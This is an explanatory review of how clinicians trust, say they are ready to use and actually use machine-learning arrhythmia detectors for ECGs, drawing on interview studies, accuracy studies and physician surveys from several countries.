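# How clinicians judge machine-learning arrhythmia detectors: trust, stated readiness and actual use

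## What does an arrhythmia detector do, and what counts as accepting one?

An arrhythmia detector is a machine-learning model that reports whether an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, shows an abnormal rhythm, and which one. Detectors now analyse ECGs from hospital machines, patches worn for a fortnight, smartwatches and implanted devices. In most of these settings a clinician still decides whether to start a drug, order another test or ignore the result. The benefit to patients therefore depends on how doctors, nurses and technicians judge the output as well as on the model's accuracy. Researchers have studied these judgements mostly through surveys and interviews, few of which cover arrhythmia detectors alone. Most cover AI-read ECGs or AI in cardiology generally.

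### The ECG and the rhythms that matter most

On an electrocardiogram (ECG), every normal heartbeat produces a P wave when the upper chambers (the atria) activate, then a QRS complex when the lower chambers (the ventricles) activate, then a T wave when the ventricles recover (Mitchell, 2024, *Ventricular Fibrillation*, a Merck Manual page for patients). Reading a rhythm mostly means checking whether each QRS complex has a P wave, how fast the complexes come and how regular they are. An arrhythmia is any departure from the normal pattern, whether too slow, too fast or irregular.

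In atrial fibrillation (AF), the atria beat irregularly and blood does not flow properly into the ventricles. On the ECG, the P waves disappear and the gaps between beats become uneven. AF is the most common arrhythmia that doctors treat, according to the US public health agency CDC. It may come in brief episodes, and some people feel nothing, but it is associated with about a fivefold higher risk of ischaemic stroke (caused by a blocked vessel) and accounts for about one stroke in seven. Blood-thinning drugs lower the risk of stroke but raise the risk of bleeding, so missed episodes and false alarms can both harm patients.

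Ventricular tachycardia (VT) is a very fast, often regular rhythm that starts in the ventricles. Ohio State Wexner Medical Center's *Ventricular arrhythmias* lists palpitations, dizziness and fainting among the effects of VT. In ventricular fibrillation (VF), chaotic electrical signals make the ventricles quiver, and the heart pumps no blood. Mitchell reports that VF causes unconsciousness within seconds and irreversible brain damage after about five minutes. Detecting VF helps only if a defibrillator is nearby, whereas a clinician can usefully act on atrial fibrillation (AF) days or weeks after the recording.

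What a detector can find depends on the type of recording. A standard clinic ECG records the heart from twelve angles, or leads, for ten seconds, so it misses any arrhythmia that doesn't occur in that time. A Holter monitor, worn for a day or two, or an adhesive patch, worn for longer, catches intermittent episodes, but two weeks of recording at 70 beats a minute contains about 1.4 million beats. No cardiologist reads them all, so technicians review the recording with software and pass on a summary with selected strips.

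Wearables usually record one lead, often while the owner is moving. *Advances in the Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram by Artificial Intelligence* (Lobodzinski and Piotrowicz, 2026) lists motion artefacts and variable electrode placement among the difficulties. Some watches have no ECG sensor and infer an irregular rhythm from the pulse, but *State of the Art of Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Electrophysiology in 2025* (Svennberg, Han and colleagues, 2025) notes that guidelines still require an ECG to diagnose AF. An implantable defibrillator (ICD) monitors the heart continuously and automatically delivers a shock when it detects VF. It also sends recordings of suspicious episodes to a clinic, where staff have to separate real arrhythmias from false detections.

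### Rules, learned detectors and predictions

Conventional ECG machines print a suggested diagnosis alongside the trace, based mostly on rules that people wrote by hand. *The emerging role of artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare* (Sau and Ng, 2023) gives the example of the PR interval, the time from the start of the P wave to the start of the QRS complex. The machine measures this interval and prints "first degree heart block" if it exceeds 200 milliseconds, a result that anyone can check by measuring the trace with a ruler.

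An arrhythmia detector has no such written rule. Its developers take thousands of ECGs that experts have already labelled and train a neural network until its outputs match the labels. The resulting criteria are encoded in many numerical weights, and nobody can read them off as a list. A well-known early network, published by Hannun and colleagues in 2019, sorted single-lead recordings into 12 rhythm classes and, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Electrophysiology*, outscored the average cardiologist. Such detectors have long been used outside the laboratory. In *Active Monitoring for AtriaL FIbrillation (AMALFI)*, a trial of remote screening for AF, the monitoring company iRhythm ran a cleared detector for 13 arrhythmias, and its technicians reviewed the findings before a report went out.

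Arrhythmia detectors, whether they use hand-written rules or learn from data, identify the rhythm on a recording. Other models use the trace to infer something a human reader cannot see in it. Sau and Ng describe networks that identify patients with a weakly pumping left ventricle, and networks that estimate, from an ECG in normal rhythm, who will develop AF. The term AI-ECG covers any ECG analysis by a model that has learned from data, including arrhythmia detection. If a detector reports AF, a clinician can check the strip for P waves, but if a model reports a high risk of future AF from a normal-looking ECG, she cannot check that on the trace and must wait or order another test. A survey that asks about "AI for ECGs" covers both situations, although a clinician's willingness to accept one kind of model is weak evidence that she would accept the other.

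Sau and Ng judged in 2023 that AI-ECG was not ready for clinical use. Regulators have since cleared several products. In November 2026 PulseAI (2026), a company in Belfast, announced US clearance for a model that analyses arrhythmias in recordings from wearables. Models that detect diseases are arriving alongside the rhythm detectors. *FDA Clears AI Product that Detects Pulmonary Hypertension from Standard ECGs* (Hodson, 2026) reported the August clearance of a program that gives a yes-or-no output on signs of high pressure in the lung arteries and is not meant to make the diagnosis alone. Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, pays hospitals about $136 for an AI-ECG assessment, according to *HeartSciences Launches New Version of MyoVista Insights with AI-ECG* (Hodson, 2026). How outputs are delivered affects whether anyone opens them, and Lobodzinski and Piotrowicz found that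 commercial outputs reach clinicians directly in the patient's chart, over a data link between systems, or as a report from a separate portal.

### Why an accurate detector can look unreliable

Sensitivity is the share of people with the arrhythmia whom the detector flags. Specificity is the share of people without it whom the detector does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of alarms that are correct. A clinician who receives the alarms mostly experiences the positive predictive value, which can be low even when sensitivity and specificity are high.

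Suppose a health service screens 10,000 people, 2% of whom have AF, with a detector whose sensitivity and specificity are both 95%.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has AF | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| Does not have AF | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 680 | 9,320 | 10,000 |

Of the 680 alarms, 190 are correct, which is 28%. The detector is working exactly as specified. People without AF outnumber people with it by 49 to 1, so a 5% error rate among them produces more alarms than a 95% success rate among the rest. In general:

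positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

where prevalence is the share of people tested who have the arrhythmia. Perfect sensitivity would hardly help here: 200 true alarms against the same 490 false ones, or 29%. Raising specificity to 99% would cut the false alarms to 98 and lift the figure to 66%. Moving the unchanged detector to a clinic where 20% of patients have AF would give 1,900 true alarms and 400 false ones per 10,000 patients, and 83% would be correct. Two clinicians could use the same software, disagree completely about how good it is, and both be describing their alarms accurately.

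Older software shows how much specificity matters. *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* reports that conventional computerised interpretation labelled 908 ECGs as AF in Swedish primary care in 2016 and was right about 846 of them, or 93%. The 62 false labels came from roughly 12,000 patients without AF, so an error rate of about 0.5% was enough to make 7% of the AF labels wrong. The study rechecked only ECGs that the software had labelled as AF or the related rhythm atrial flutter, so it cannot show how many cases the software missed.

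A study of multi-day recordings found a result close to the 28% example. In *Artificial intelligence for direct-to-physician reporting of ambulatory electrocardiography*, Johnson, Zadrozniak and colleagues (2025) ran a detector called DeepRhythmAI on recordings from 14,606 patients, averaging 14 days each, and compared it with the work of 167 ECG technicians. Panels of cardiologists judged a sample of 5,235 rhythm events. For VT lasting at least ten seconds, the detector had a sensitivity of 98.0% and a specificity of 98.2%, but only 27.2% of its VT alarms were correct. For AF, its specificity was slightly lower (96.9%), but 82.3% of alarms were correct because AF was much more common. The published rates imply that roughly 13% of patients had AF and fewer than 1% had VT that long.

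The technicians' VT alarms were right far more often, 67.7% of the time, but the technicians caught only 64.4% of the VT. Across all the arrhythmias that the study classed as critical, they missed a diagnosis in 44.3 patients per 1,000, against 3.2 for the detector. The detector raised a false critical alarm about once every 6 recordings, and the technicians about once every 14. A cardiologist who received both sets of reports, without the panels' verdicts, would notice the detector's extra false alarms but have no way of noticing the technicians' misses, because technicians don't report arrhythmias they didn't see. Some of the study's authors work for Medicalgorithmics, the Polish company behind the model. The study is good evidence about accuracy, but it compared annotations without following what physicians did with them, so it doesn't show how a clinician would react to alarms that are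 mostly wrong.

### Trust, stated readiness, actual use and reliance

"Acceptance" can mean several things, and a clinician may accept a detector in one sense but not another. Suppose a hospital has installed a detector for multi-day recordings. A cardiologist there believes that its AF reports are good enough to act on and that its VT alarms are not. That belief is her trust, and it concerns particular outputs more than AI in general. In a survey, she rates the statement "I would use AI to read ECGs in my practice" on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), a format known as a Likert item. Her answer, a 4, is her stated readiness.

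Over the next month 100 reports come in, and the hospital's software logs that she opened 35. The log records actual use. If she tells an interviewer that she opens most of them, that is self-reported use, which is weaker evidence. Reliance concerns what she does after opening a report. If she prescribes a blood thinner whenever the report lists AF, without looking at the strip, she relies on the detector completely, even when it is wrong. The tendency to accept automated outputs that should be rejected is called automation bias. If she dismisses a true VT alarm because the last six were false, she is relying on the detector too little.

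If a cardiologist's hospital routes every recording through the detector, she uses it daily whether or not she trusts it. Or she might trust it but rarely open it because the reports are in a separate portal that needs another password. More reliance is not necessarily better. When about a quarter of ventricular tachycardia (VT) alarms are correct, it is sensible for her to check every one, though she might well score as a sceptic on a questionnaire.

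Many surveys borrow their questions from models that link beliefs to use. The Technology Acceptance Model (TAM) treats two beliefs as the core drivers of adoption: that a tool is useful and that it is easy to use. The Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology (UTAUT), which Venkatesh and colleagues proposed in 2003, has four factors: performance expectancy (the tool will improve my work), effort expectancy (it will be easy to use), social influence (people who matter to me think I should use it) and facilitating conditions (my organisation provides the equipment and support). *The Willingness of Doctors to Adopt Artificial Intelligence–Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* describes these factors as acting on behaviour through willingness. A single questionnaire can measure both the beliefs and the willingness, and the research often stops there, although intentions predict behaviour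 only imperfectly.

Even intention is hard to explain with the UTAUT factors. In *Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Practice Among Chinese Physicians*, Shi, Tian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 4,024 physicians between January and April 2024 about AI medical tools in general, whether or not they had used any. The four UTAUT factors and a fifth, the expected benefit to patients and clinical quality, together explained 21.6% of the variation in intention. Part of the reason is that between 91% and 96% of the physicians said they were willing on each of six yes-or-no questions, which leaves little variation to explain.

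## What do clinicians think of the automated ECG readings they already have?

Computers have helped to interpret ECGs since the 1950s, so most clinicians knew machine readings long before anyone offered them an arrhythmia detector. When clinicians are asked about AI, the diagnosis printed on the trace is often the only relevant experience they have. Three interview studies explore that experience, two from countries where the printed reading is routine and one from Ethiopia, where some hospitals were already piloting an AI tool. Interviews with a few dozen people show the reasons behind an opinion but not how common it is.

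### Taught to ignore the printed line

*Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications for computerised interpretation* (Hughes-Noehrer, Channer and colleagues, 2025) is based on interviews with 23 clinicians in Britain's National Health Service between December 2023 and April 2024. The researchers recruited a convenience sample (people who were easy to reach) through a mailing list and word of mouth, and gave each participant a £50 voucher. Eight worked in emergency medicine, five in cardiology and five in anaesthesia or critical care. The rest were three general practitioners (GPs) and two newly qualified doctors.

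Most of the clinicians distrusted the printed reading. One called it "wildly inaccurate" and another "dangerous". Some of this distrust came from teaching. An emergency consultant said that ignoring the automated reading is probably the first thing students learn about ECGs, and a junior doctor had heard much the same at medical school. Clinicians can therefore distrust the software without having checked how often it is wrong.

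Even with this teaching, the machine's line is hard to ignore. The same junior doctor described being "terrified" by an ECG on which the machine had printed "STEMI", short for ST-elevation myocardial infarction, a heart attack that needs emergency treatment to reopen an artery. The doctor could not find the STEMI on the trace. The quoted account doesn't give the patient's final diagnosis. Hughes-Noehrer and colleagues found that less experienced doctors worried about their own reading when the machine contradicted it. A few interviewees used the software as a check, reading the trace first and then comparing their answer with the machine's.

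An older survey suggests that GPs are less critical of the readings. Wong, Kok and colleagues (2020), in *Screening for atrial fibrillation and other arrhythmias in primary care*, surveyed 463 Australian GPs between October 2018 and March 2019. Among the 456 who knew that ECG machines print an interpretation, 51.5% found it slightly helpful or not helpful at all, 34.9% moderately helpful, and 13.6% very or extremely helpful. The respondents were volunteers, and more than half first heard of the survey through a Facebook group for GPs. Most (82%) were very or extremely confident that they could recognise AF themselves, which may have made the software's help seem unnecessary.

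*Physicians’ perspectives on artificial intelligence in electrocardiography in clinical practice* (Allgårdh, Helgesson and Kihlbom, 2026) reports more discriminating opinions from 12 physicians interviewed in Stockholm between February and April 2024. All 12 read ECGs daily or almost daily and routinely saw readings from the same conventional software. None had used AI-ECG in practice. Several trusted the software to recognise a normal ECG and to measure intervals such as the width of the QRS complex. Some also valued its sensitivity to severe abnormalities. The physicians complained about false alarms and vague statements. One described the irritation of reading "nonspecific ST-T changes" after already considering and dismissing those changes. Another did not rely on the readings at all.

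The Stockholm physicians worried that colleagues would rely too heavily on AI-ECG, and they disagreed somewhat about who should be responsible for its mistakes. One wanted an AI output to be treated like a laboratory result, which is not valid until a physician has checked and signed it. Whoever signed would be responsible for a wrong diagnosis. Another held the developers responsible for making the software work, and accepted responsibility for decisions made with the patient. The first arrangement is clear, but it could take a lot of time. As one interviewee pointed out, a tool that finds more abnormalities gives physicians more findings to assess.

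Eight of the 12 physicians were referred by the first four, so they may share the outlook of one professional circle. Allgårdh and colleagues also acknowledge that some questions were leading, because they named possible problems with AI-ECG before the physicians had raised any. The physicians' worries about AI therefore deserve less weight than their remarks about which conventional readings are reliable, because those remarks came from daily use.

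### When there is no cardiologist to ask

Ethiopian clinicians were comparing machine readings with a different alternative, because many patients there would otherwise have only a paper trace that nobody nearby can interpret with confidence. For *Healthcare Providers’ Perceptions and Multi-Level Determinants of Adoption of an AI-Powered Electrocardiography*, Boltena, El-Khatib and colleagues (2026) interviewed 31 providers in September and October 2025: 13 cardiologists or internists, ten nurses, six GPs and two anaesthesiologists. The providers worked in nine hospitals according to the paper's results, though its methods section gives ten. Five of the hospitals were piloting an AI tool that interprets ECGs, and four were due to receive it.

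The interviewees were enthusiastic, mostly about using the tool in places with fewer specialists than their own. The head nurse of an intensive care unit argued that it would matter most in general hospitals, where there may be no cardiologist to spot an emergency. A GP said that it had already reduced unnecessary referrals. Few other remarks described an effect that had already occurred, and the study did not count referrals.

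Scarcity seems to have made these clinicians more hopeful but no more tolerant of mistakes. Another head nurse wanted 99% accuracy and would treat anything less accurate as only a guide. An internist wanted researchers to compare the tool with expert readings first. Others would start with non-critical patients, and several insisted that the clinician must make the final decision. Boltena and colleagues list 99% accuracy among the conditions for trust, but overall accuracy is a poor target for an arrhythmia detector, because if 2% of patients have AF, software that never flags anyone is 98% accurate.

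Standards should arguably be stricter where specialists are scarce, because nobody is available to catch the errors. In the Swedish primary-care study, *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter*, cardiologists corrected all nine false readings that physicians asked them about. But a patient at a remote clinic may otherwise get no competent reading at all, so a tool with a moderate error rate could still be an improvement. Deciding this would require error rates from those clinics with and without the tool, which could not be obtained from the interviews.

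The enthusiasm should also be discounted somewhat, because the lead researchers work at an institute of Ethiopia's health ministry, preparations for a national rollout were under way, and department heads helped to identify the interviewees. Boltena and colleagues acknowledge that institutional interest in AI may have encouraged favourable answers. They also combine the answers of pilot users with those of people still waiting for the tool, so the study can't show whether using it changed anyone's mind.

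### How often conventional software gets the rhythm wrong

In 2021 a Japanese task force wrote in its *Expert consensus document on automated diagnosis of the electrocardiogram* that nobody had yet reported reliable large-scale figures on wrong automated diagnoses, and that published rates varied with the type of institution. Larger studies have appeared since, but they measure different things. *Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations* (Chiu, Sahashi and colleagues, 2025) compared the software's draft with the physician's final report for 159,630 ECGs from a Los Angeles hospital. *Validity of Computer-interpreted “Normal” and “Otherwise Normal” ECG in Emergency Department Triage* (Deutsch, Poroksy and colleagues, 2023) checked 2,275 ECGs that the software had labelled normal, or normal apart from something minor such as a slow pulse, against a cardiologist's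 reading of each. Both studies used GE's Marquette 12SL program. The Swedish figures come from a different program and from experts' rechecks.

| What the software printed | Setting | Share that physicians rejected | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atrial fibrillation | Swedish primary care, 2016 | 7% | *Erroneous computer-based interpretations* |
| Atrial flutter | Swedish primary care, 2016 | 34% | *Erroneous computer-based interpretations* |
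| "Normal" or "otherwise normal" | Massachusetts emergency department, 2018–2021 | 3% | Deutsch and colleagues |

The figures fit the Stockholm physicians' view quite well. Cardiologists rarely disputed a normal reading, and none of the 2,275 patients turned out to have a STEMI, though the patients were fairly young (median age 47) and the study did not look for blocked arteries that cause no ST elevation. Abnormal-rhythm labels were less accurate, and their accuracy varied greatly by label. AF labels were right 93 times in 100, so they deserve a check, but "wildly inaccurate" is an unfair description of them. The phrase is easier to defend for flutter, where a third of the labels were false. Earlier hospital studies reviewed in the Swedish paper found that 9% to 19% of AF or flutter labels were false.

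About half of the false labels in the Swedish study came from extra beats, which make an otherwise normal rhythm irregular. Patient records included the primary-care physician's own reading for 77 of the 89 false labels, and in 36 of those cases the physician had accepted the error. Twelve patients started blood thinners they did not need as a result, though the researchers found no major bleeding among them.

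The Los Angeles records are harder to interpret. Physicians edited 31.3% of the machine's reports, and within those edited reports they deleted 28% of the abnormal-rhythm terms. The share deleted across all reports must be lower, because unedited reports kept all their terms. Chiu and colleagues counted any difference in wording as an edit, so the edits include changes of phrasing as well as corrected mistakes. Physicians also disagree with one another. In *Deep learning-based analysis of 12-lead electrocardiograms in school-age children*, three physicians initially gave the same interpretation for only 222 of 310 ECGs. An unedited report may also still contain an error, as the Swedish cases show. The edits therefore measure disagreement, and the true error rate could be higher or lower.

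In Los Angeles, physicians edited 42.2% of all reports in 2011–12 and 18.4% in 2023, by which time the hospital had moved to newer versions of the software. The rate did not fall steadily (it reached 47.6% in 2015–16), and eight physicians read more than half of the sample, so changes in staff or habits may explain part of the drop. If better software explains the rest, doctors who learned a decade ago to ignore the readings now have less reason to do so.

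*The most common errors in automatic ECG interpretation* (Kraik, Dykiert and colleagues, 2025), a Polish study, had less encouraging results. It tested a different device on 526 adults with cardiovascular complaints and found at least one error in about 39% of the readings. Most of these errors did not concern rhythm. In 41 people, about 8% of the total, the device reported a rhythm abnormality that was not there, and in 33, about 6%, it missed a real one. It mistook one man's pacemaker rhythm for atrial flutter. Errors of all kinds were more frequent in people aged 60 or over (46%) than in younger people (32%), which matters for AF because it mostly affects older people.

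Implanted monitors have produced even more false alarms. *High Specificity Wearable Device With Photoplethysmography and Six-Lead Electrocardiography for Atrial Fibrillation* cites a study of loop recorders, small devices under the skin that track heart rhythm continuously. Among patients monitored for AF, 201 of 440 transmissions were false positives, and staff took an estimated 30 to 45 minutes to handle each one.

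False alarms are also the errors that clinicians are most likely to remember. The frightening STEMI alert in the British interviews is an example, even though some software misses real STEMIs far more often than it raises false alarms. *Human–Computer Agreement of Electrocardiogram Interpretation* describes a test on 200 ECGs recorded before patients reached hospital. The computer raised no false STEMI alarms among the 100 patients without one, but missed 42 of the 100 real cases. Other programs do raise false alarms. Kraik and colleagues cite false STEMI diagnosis rates from 0% to 42%, so a doctor's bad experience with one machine is weak evidence about the machine at another hospital.

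People find some of these rhythms difficult too. In *Performance of an artificial intelligence-powered smartphone application in the UK clinical settings*, health professionals recognised AF in 65 of 76 readings but atrial flutter in only 42 of 76. A clinician who ignores the software's flutter labels and reads the ECG herself may not do much better.

Clinicians therefore have reason to distrust some of the machine's outputs. It makes sense to check every abnormal-rhythm label, especially flutter. Clinicians who follow the blanket advice to ignore the machine lose its normal readings and measurements, the parts the Stockholm physicians found useful.

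### The fear of losing the skill

Clinicians in all three countries worried about deskilling, the loss of an ability through lack of practice, though none of the British interviewees expected AI to take their job. One consultant in anaesthesia and critical care thought that doctors who receive ready-made diagnoses would stop practising interpretation and become "lazy", but accepted this as part of how medicine develops. Others were more concerned about juniors who would never have worked without the tool. In Ethiopia, an internist argued that ECG interpretation takes weeks or months to learn and that people will take an easier route if offered one. Some clinicians thought that software that marks the relevant part of the trace could instead teach people to read it.

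These are predictions, and none of the three studies tested anyone's ability to read an ECG, let alone before and after years of using a tool. The Los Angeles records are only weak evidence about the effect of experience. Physicians with less than 15 years' experience changed 24.7% of the machine's reports, compared with 41.5% for those with 16 to 23 years. Chiu and colleagues suggest that physicians may scrutinize the reports more as they gain experience, but those with more than 36 years changed only 28.4%, much closer to the least experienced group.

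Software can erode clinicians' skills only if they rely on it, so interviewees who dismissed the current readings but worried about deskilling must have expected the next tool to be good enough to rely on.

### A known tool and an imagined one

That expectation was strong in Britain, where all 23 interviewees thought that digital technology would improve how clinicians record and interpret ECGs. Hughes-Noehrer and colleagues observed that the interviewees seemed to regard AI as fundamentally different from the software they distrusted. But some were uneasy about software that names a disease from the trace without other information about the patient, and one feared that highlighting one part of an ECG would draw attention away from the rest.

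One explanation for the contrast is that these clinicians were well informed. Models that learn from data can outperform hand-written rules, including at detecting AF. *Enhanced detection of atrial fibrillation in single-lead electrocardiograms* (De Guio, Rienstra and colleagues, 2025) compared a learned detector with a rule-based algorithm on the same 8,528 short recordings from a handheld device. The learned detector detected 84.2% of the AF, compared with 48.7% for the rule-based algorithm, and 78.0% of its AF alarms were correct, compared with 57.7%.

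The gap is wide, but the comparison favours the detector in several ways. Some of the researchers work for Idoven, which makes the detector. The rule-based algorithm was a published method with a simplified final step, not the software in a commercial ECG machine. Cardiologists rechecked the original labels mainly where these disagreed with the learned detector, so label errors that matched its output would usually have gone uncorrected. The study supports the belief that machine learning helps, but it doesn't show how much better a hospital's next system would be than its present one.

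The other explanation is that the clinicians were comparing a tool whose faults they knew with one whose faults they had not yet seen. Several details of the interviews support this. None of the Stockholm physicians had used AI-ECG. The British researchers showed their interviewees coloured ECGs from an algorithm the researchers were still developing, and the clinicians liked them. That algorithm followed explicit rules, as most conventional software does, and the interviewees attached little importance to this, so their approval is unlikely to have been based on the advantages of machine learning.

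Many of the British clinicians also said they would trust AI, even without an explanation of its output, provided it was accurate. The main complaint about the existing software is that it is inaccurate, so clinicians would presumably trust conventional software on the same condition.

The Stockholm physicians' views of AI-ECG were closer to their experience with existing software. One said that a "normal" reading from today's software is probably right, and another predicted the same of AI-ECG in almost the same words. A third would not accept an AI diagnosis of AF without more solid evidence. Allgårdh and colleagues suggest that experience with conventional software may shape trust in its successor. If so, past false alarms would reduce trust in new products, however different the technology.

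The second explanation accounts for more of what the interviewees said, even if the first turns out to be right about the technology. Their warmth towards AI is best understood as approval of an accurate tool, which a real detector may not be. The learned detector that Johnson and colleagues tested missed far fewer dangerous arrhythmias than technicians did, but it raised false alarms more than twice as often. Clinicians who call today's software over-sensitive might well say the same of that detector.

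## How ready do clinicians say they are to use AI in cardiology?

The surveys most relevant to arrhythmia detectors cover smartwatches and handheld recorders. The software in these devices labels a rhythm, and the physician decides what to do about it. Emergency physicians and sports cardiologists have answered one or two questions about AI-ECG. Surveys from Denmark, France, Italy and the United States cover AI in cardiology much more broadly.

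### When a patient brings in a recording

Physicians' readiness to act on a wearable's recording depends heavily on whether it is an ECG or a pulse recording. *Role of wearable rhythm recordings in clinical decision making* (2020) describes a survey of 417 physicians in 42 countries. Given a single-lead ECG suggesting AF, 90% said they would order further tests. If the patient had symptoms, 59% would start a blood thinner, compared with 21% if the patient had none. Few would start treatment based on a pulse recording, with or without symptoms. For a fast, regular rhythm, 51% thought a single-lead ECG was enough to justify an invasive test with catheters inside the heart, and 22% thought the same of a pulse recording.

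A later survey of 539 cardiologists, which *Wearables in Wales* (2024) cites, found similar readiness. Of those who answered, 83% would diagnose AF from a wearable's single-lead ECG, and 73% of that group (about 61% of all respondents) would start a blood thinner without further investigation. Only 44% of the Welsh cardiologists had diagnosed AF from a wearable, but that figure measures past action rather than willingness, and some who would accept such a tracing may not yet have needed to. Lack of opportunity is probably not the whole explanation, because most of the Welsh respondents regularly received referrals prompted by wearables. They also had conflicting advice. European guidance accepted a 30-second single-lead tracing as proof of AF, Britain's NICE guidelines did not support using consumer wearables to diagnose it, and no respondent had local guidelines.

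Physicians remained reluctant to use pulse-based devices after the European Heart Rhythm Association's 2022 practical guide accepted them for detecting arrhythmias in patients with symptoms and for AF screening. In *Physician Preferences in Using Novel Digital Devices*, Manninger, Zweiker and colleagues (2024) asked about 500 physicians in 30 countries to choose a first test for three hypothetical patients: a healthy 45-year-old man with palpitations, and a 70-year-old woman with hypertension and diabetes, once with palpitations and once without. Between 8% and 10% chose a pulse-based device, depending on the patient. For the woman without symptoms, 29% chose no monitoring at all, so some of the reluctance in her case was about screening rather than the device.

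Even among the 41 physicians who chose a pulse-based device for the woman with palpitations, only 27% would have stopped investigating after a week of normal readings. Hostility to the product is unlikely to explain this result, because one author lists an affiliation with Qompium, the Belgian company whose FibriCheck database supplied the sample reports.

Manninger and colleagues' survey is also the best source on electrophysiologists, the cardiologists who specialise in heart rhythm. They made up 29% of the sample. Of these, 92% had experience with ECG-based digital devices, compared with 68% of the other physicians, and 60% had experience with pulse-based ones, compared with 34%. If a first test found nothing in the woman with palpitations, 42.5% of electrophysiologists would try a single-lead ECG device that she could use when symptoms came on, compared with 24% of the others. Electrophysiologists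 were therefore more willing than their colleagues to use new ECG devices, but hardly more willing to start with pulse-based ones. A pulse recording contains no P waves to check, which may be why so many respondents wanted an ECG before acting.

None of these questions mentioned AI, and a physician who accepts a wearable's ECG may be trusting her own reading of the trace more than the software's label. The surveys show how far physicians would act on each kind of recording, but not how much that depends on the software rather than on their own reading.

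The most recent figures cover all wearable data. The American Medical Association (AMA) *Multi-Country Study on Consumer Wearable Data in Clinical Practice* (2026), conducted with the website Medscape, surveyed 2,222 physicians in the United States, Canada and four European countries between January and early March 2026. It is separate from the AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), which covers AI in medicine generally. Depending on the country, 62% to 70% of physicians reviewed patients' heart data at least sometimes, and 46% to 66% reviewed "events/alerts", which would include a watch's warning of an irregular rhythm.

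Cardiologists were the most engaged of the five specialties compared in O'Reilly's *Which specialties lead the way on using wearable data for care*. Of these cardiologists, 82% saw some advantage for patient care and 48% used wearable data weekly, but only 11% had integrated the data into their clinical workflow. Another 39% expected to do so within a year. Among primary care physicians, 74% saw an advantage and 2% had integrated the data.

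The AMA describes the obstacles as mostly structural, meaning payment, liability and workflow more than motivation, but its own survey suggests that trust matters more than this implies. Physicians who had integrated wearable data were more confident about interpreting it, trusted its accuracy more and worried less about false positives than physicians who had not. Using the data may have made them more confident, though, and a single survey can't establish which came first. The survey also excluded prescription devices such as mobile cardiac telemetry, so its results are a better guide to opinions about a patient's own watch than about a detector in a hospital's monitoring service.

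### General practice, emergency medicine and sport

Australian GPs had little interest in recording a patient's heart rhythm themselves when Wong and colleagues surveyed them in 2018 and 2019. About 92% had never used a handheld ECG device, and 60% had never used one and were not considering it. Only 22.5% were very or extremely confident that such a device gave good enough information to detect AF, and 11% were that confident about detecting complete heart block, in which no signals pass from the atria to the ventricles.

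By early 2026, according to O'Reilly, 89% of primary care physicians in the AMA's six countries reviewed wearable data at least sometimes. That figure includes GPs who only glance at a patient's step count, while the Australians were considering whether to record an ECG with a device of their own, so the two figures don't show that GPs changed their minds. Patients have been buying watches in the meantime, so GPs now see the data whether or not they wanted it.

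One survey asked emergency physicians more directly about software that reads ECGs. For *Early Insights Among Emergency Medicine Physicians on Artificial Intelligence*, Shy, Baloescu and colleagues (2025) surveyed members of the American College of Emergency Physicians between September 2024 and February 2025 and received 658 replies, from under 2% of the membership. Thirty-one per cent of respondents used AI tools that their hospital had not integrated into its systems. Of that group, 41% apparently used one to interpret ECGs, which would be about 13% of all respondents. The 41% can't refer to the whole sample, because the same list gives 63% for chatbots and similar programs, more than the 31% who used any such tool. The published results don't separate rhythm detection from finding heart attacks, which may matter more to emergency physicians.

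These physicians were a small minority (13%), but they had sought out an ECG tool that their employer did not provide in its own systems. Among their colleagues, 75% agreed that AI would make emergency care more efficient, but fewer (57%) agreed that it would improve patient care.

Hard training changes the heart in ways that resemble disease on an ECG, so sports cardiologists have a particular reason to want help. Androulakis, MacLachlan and colleagues (2026), in *ECG interpretation in athletes by expert sports cardiologists and nonspecialist medical professionals*, surveyed 242 European clinicians between March and June 2025. Asked whether AI could be useful in ECG interpretation, 74% agreed, 13% disagreed and 13% were unsure. The article groups this question with those for specialists, about 50 of whom answered, but it also attributes the result to participants in general.

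About 60% of the specialists agreed that they and their colleagues differ significantly in how they read athletes' ECGs. Only 38% thought the current international criteria were adequate for extra beats from the ventricles, which can be harmless or a warning of a dangerous arrhythmia. These problems make AI attractive as a second reader. But clinicians can agree that AI "could be useful" without being willing to clear an athlete for competition on its advice, and Androulakis and colleagues found that most clinicians saw it as support for a decision.

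### Four surveys of AI in cardiology

For *Danish cardiologists' attitude towards clinical AI support* (2025), Rand, Ringgaard and colleagues handed out paper questionnaires at eight cardiology departments in 2024. The 60 respondents worked at hospitals taking part in a trial of PM-Heart, a machine-learning model that predicts death in patients with ischaemic heart disease, in which narrowed arteries reduce blood flow to the heart muscle. They rated ten statements from 1 to 5. Most agreed that they were optimistic about AI in cardiology (68%), willing to spend time learning to use it (65%) and interested in using it for their own patients (63%). About a third agreed with the statement "I trust AI to deliver accurate predictions", and about a third disagreed. Some doubted that AI would make patient care safer (27%) or save time (25%).

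The statement about accuracy doesn't specify a model, so a respondent could have been thinking of PM-Heart, a chatbot or the interpretation printed on an ECG. Physicians also can't check a predicted death against the record the way they can check a reported rhythm.

The largest of the four surveys, *Artificial intelligence adoption in French cardiovascular care* (Bouali, Domart and colleagues, 2026), collected answers from 756 professionals between December 2024 and March 2025. Of these, 58% were cardiologists and 24% were allied-health professionals, such as nurses and radiology technicians. The rest included managers, engineers and a few AI developers. Overall, 23% used AI at least weekly, about 40% used it occasionally and 37% never used it. Only 7.8% had formal training in it.

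These figures cover any AI that respondents recognised in their work. Image analysis was the most common tool, used by 47% of the cardiologists, while 21% used chatbots in clinical practice. Electrophysiologists, the respondents most likely to have used an arrhythmia detector, made up 17.9% of the physicians, but the main results don't report their answers separately.

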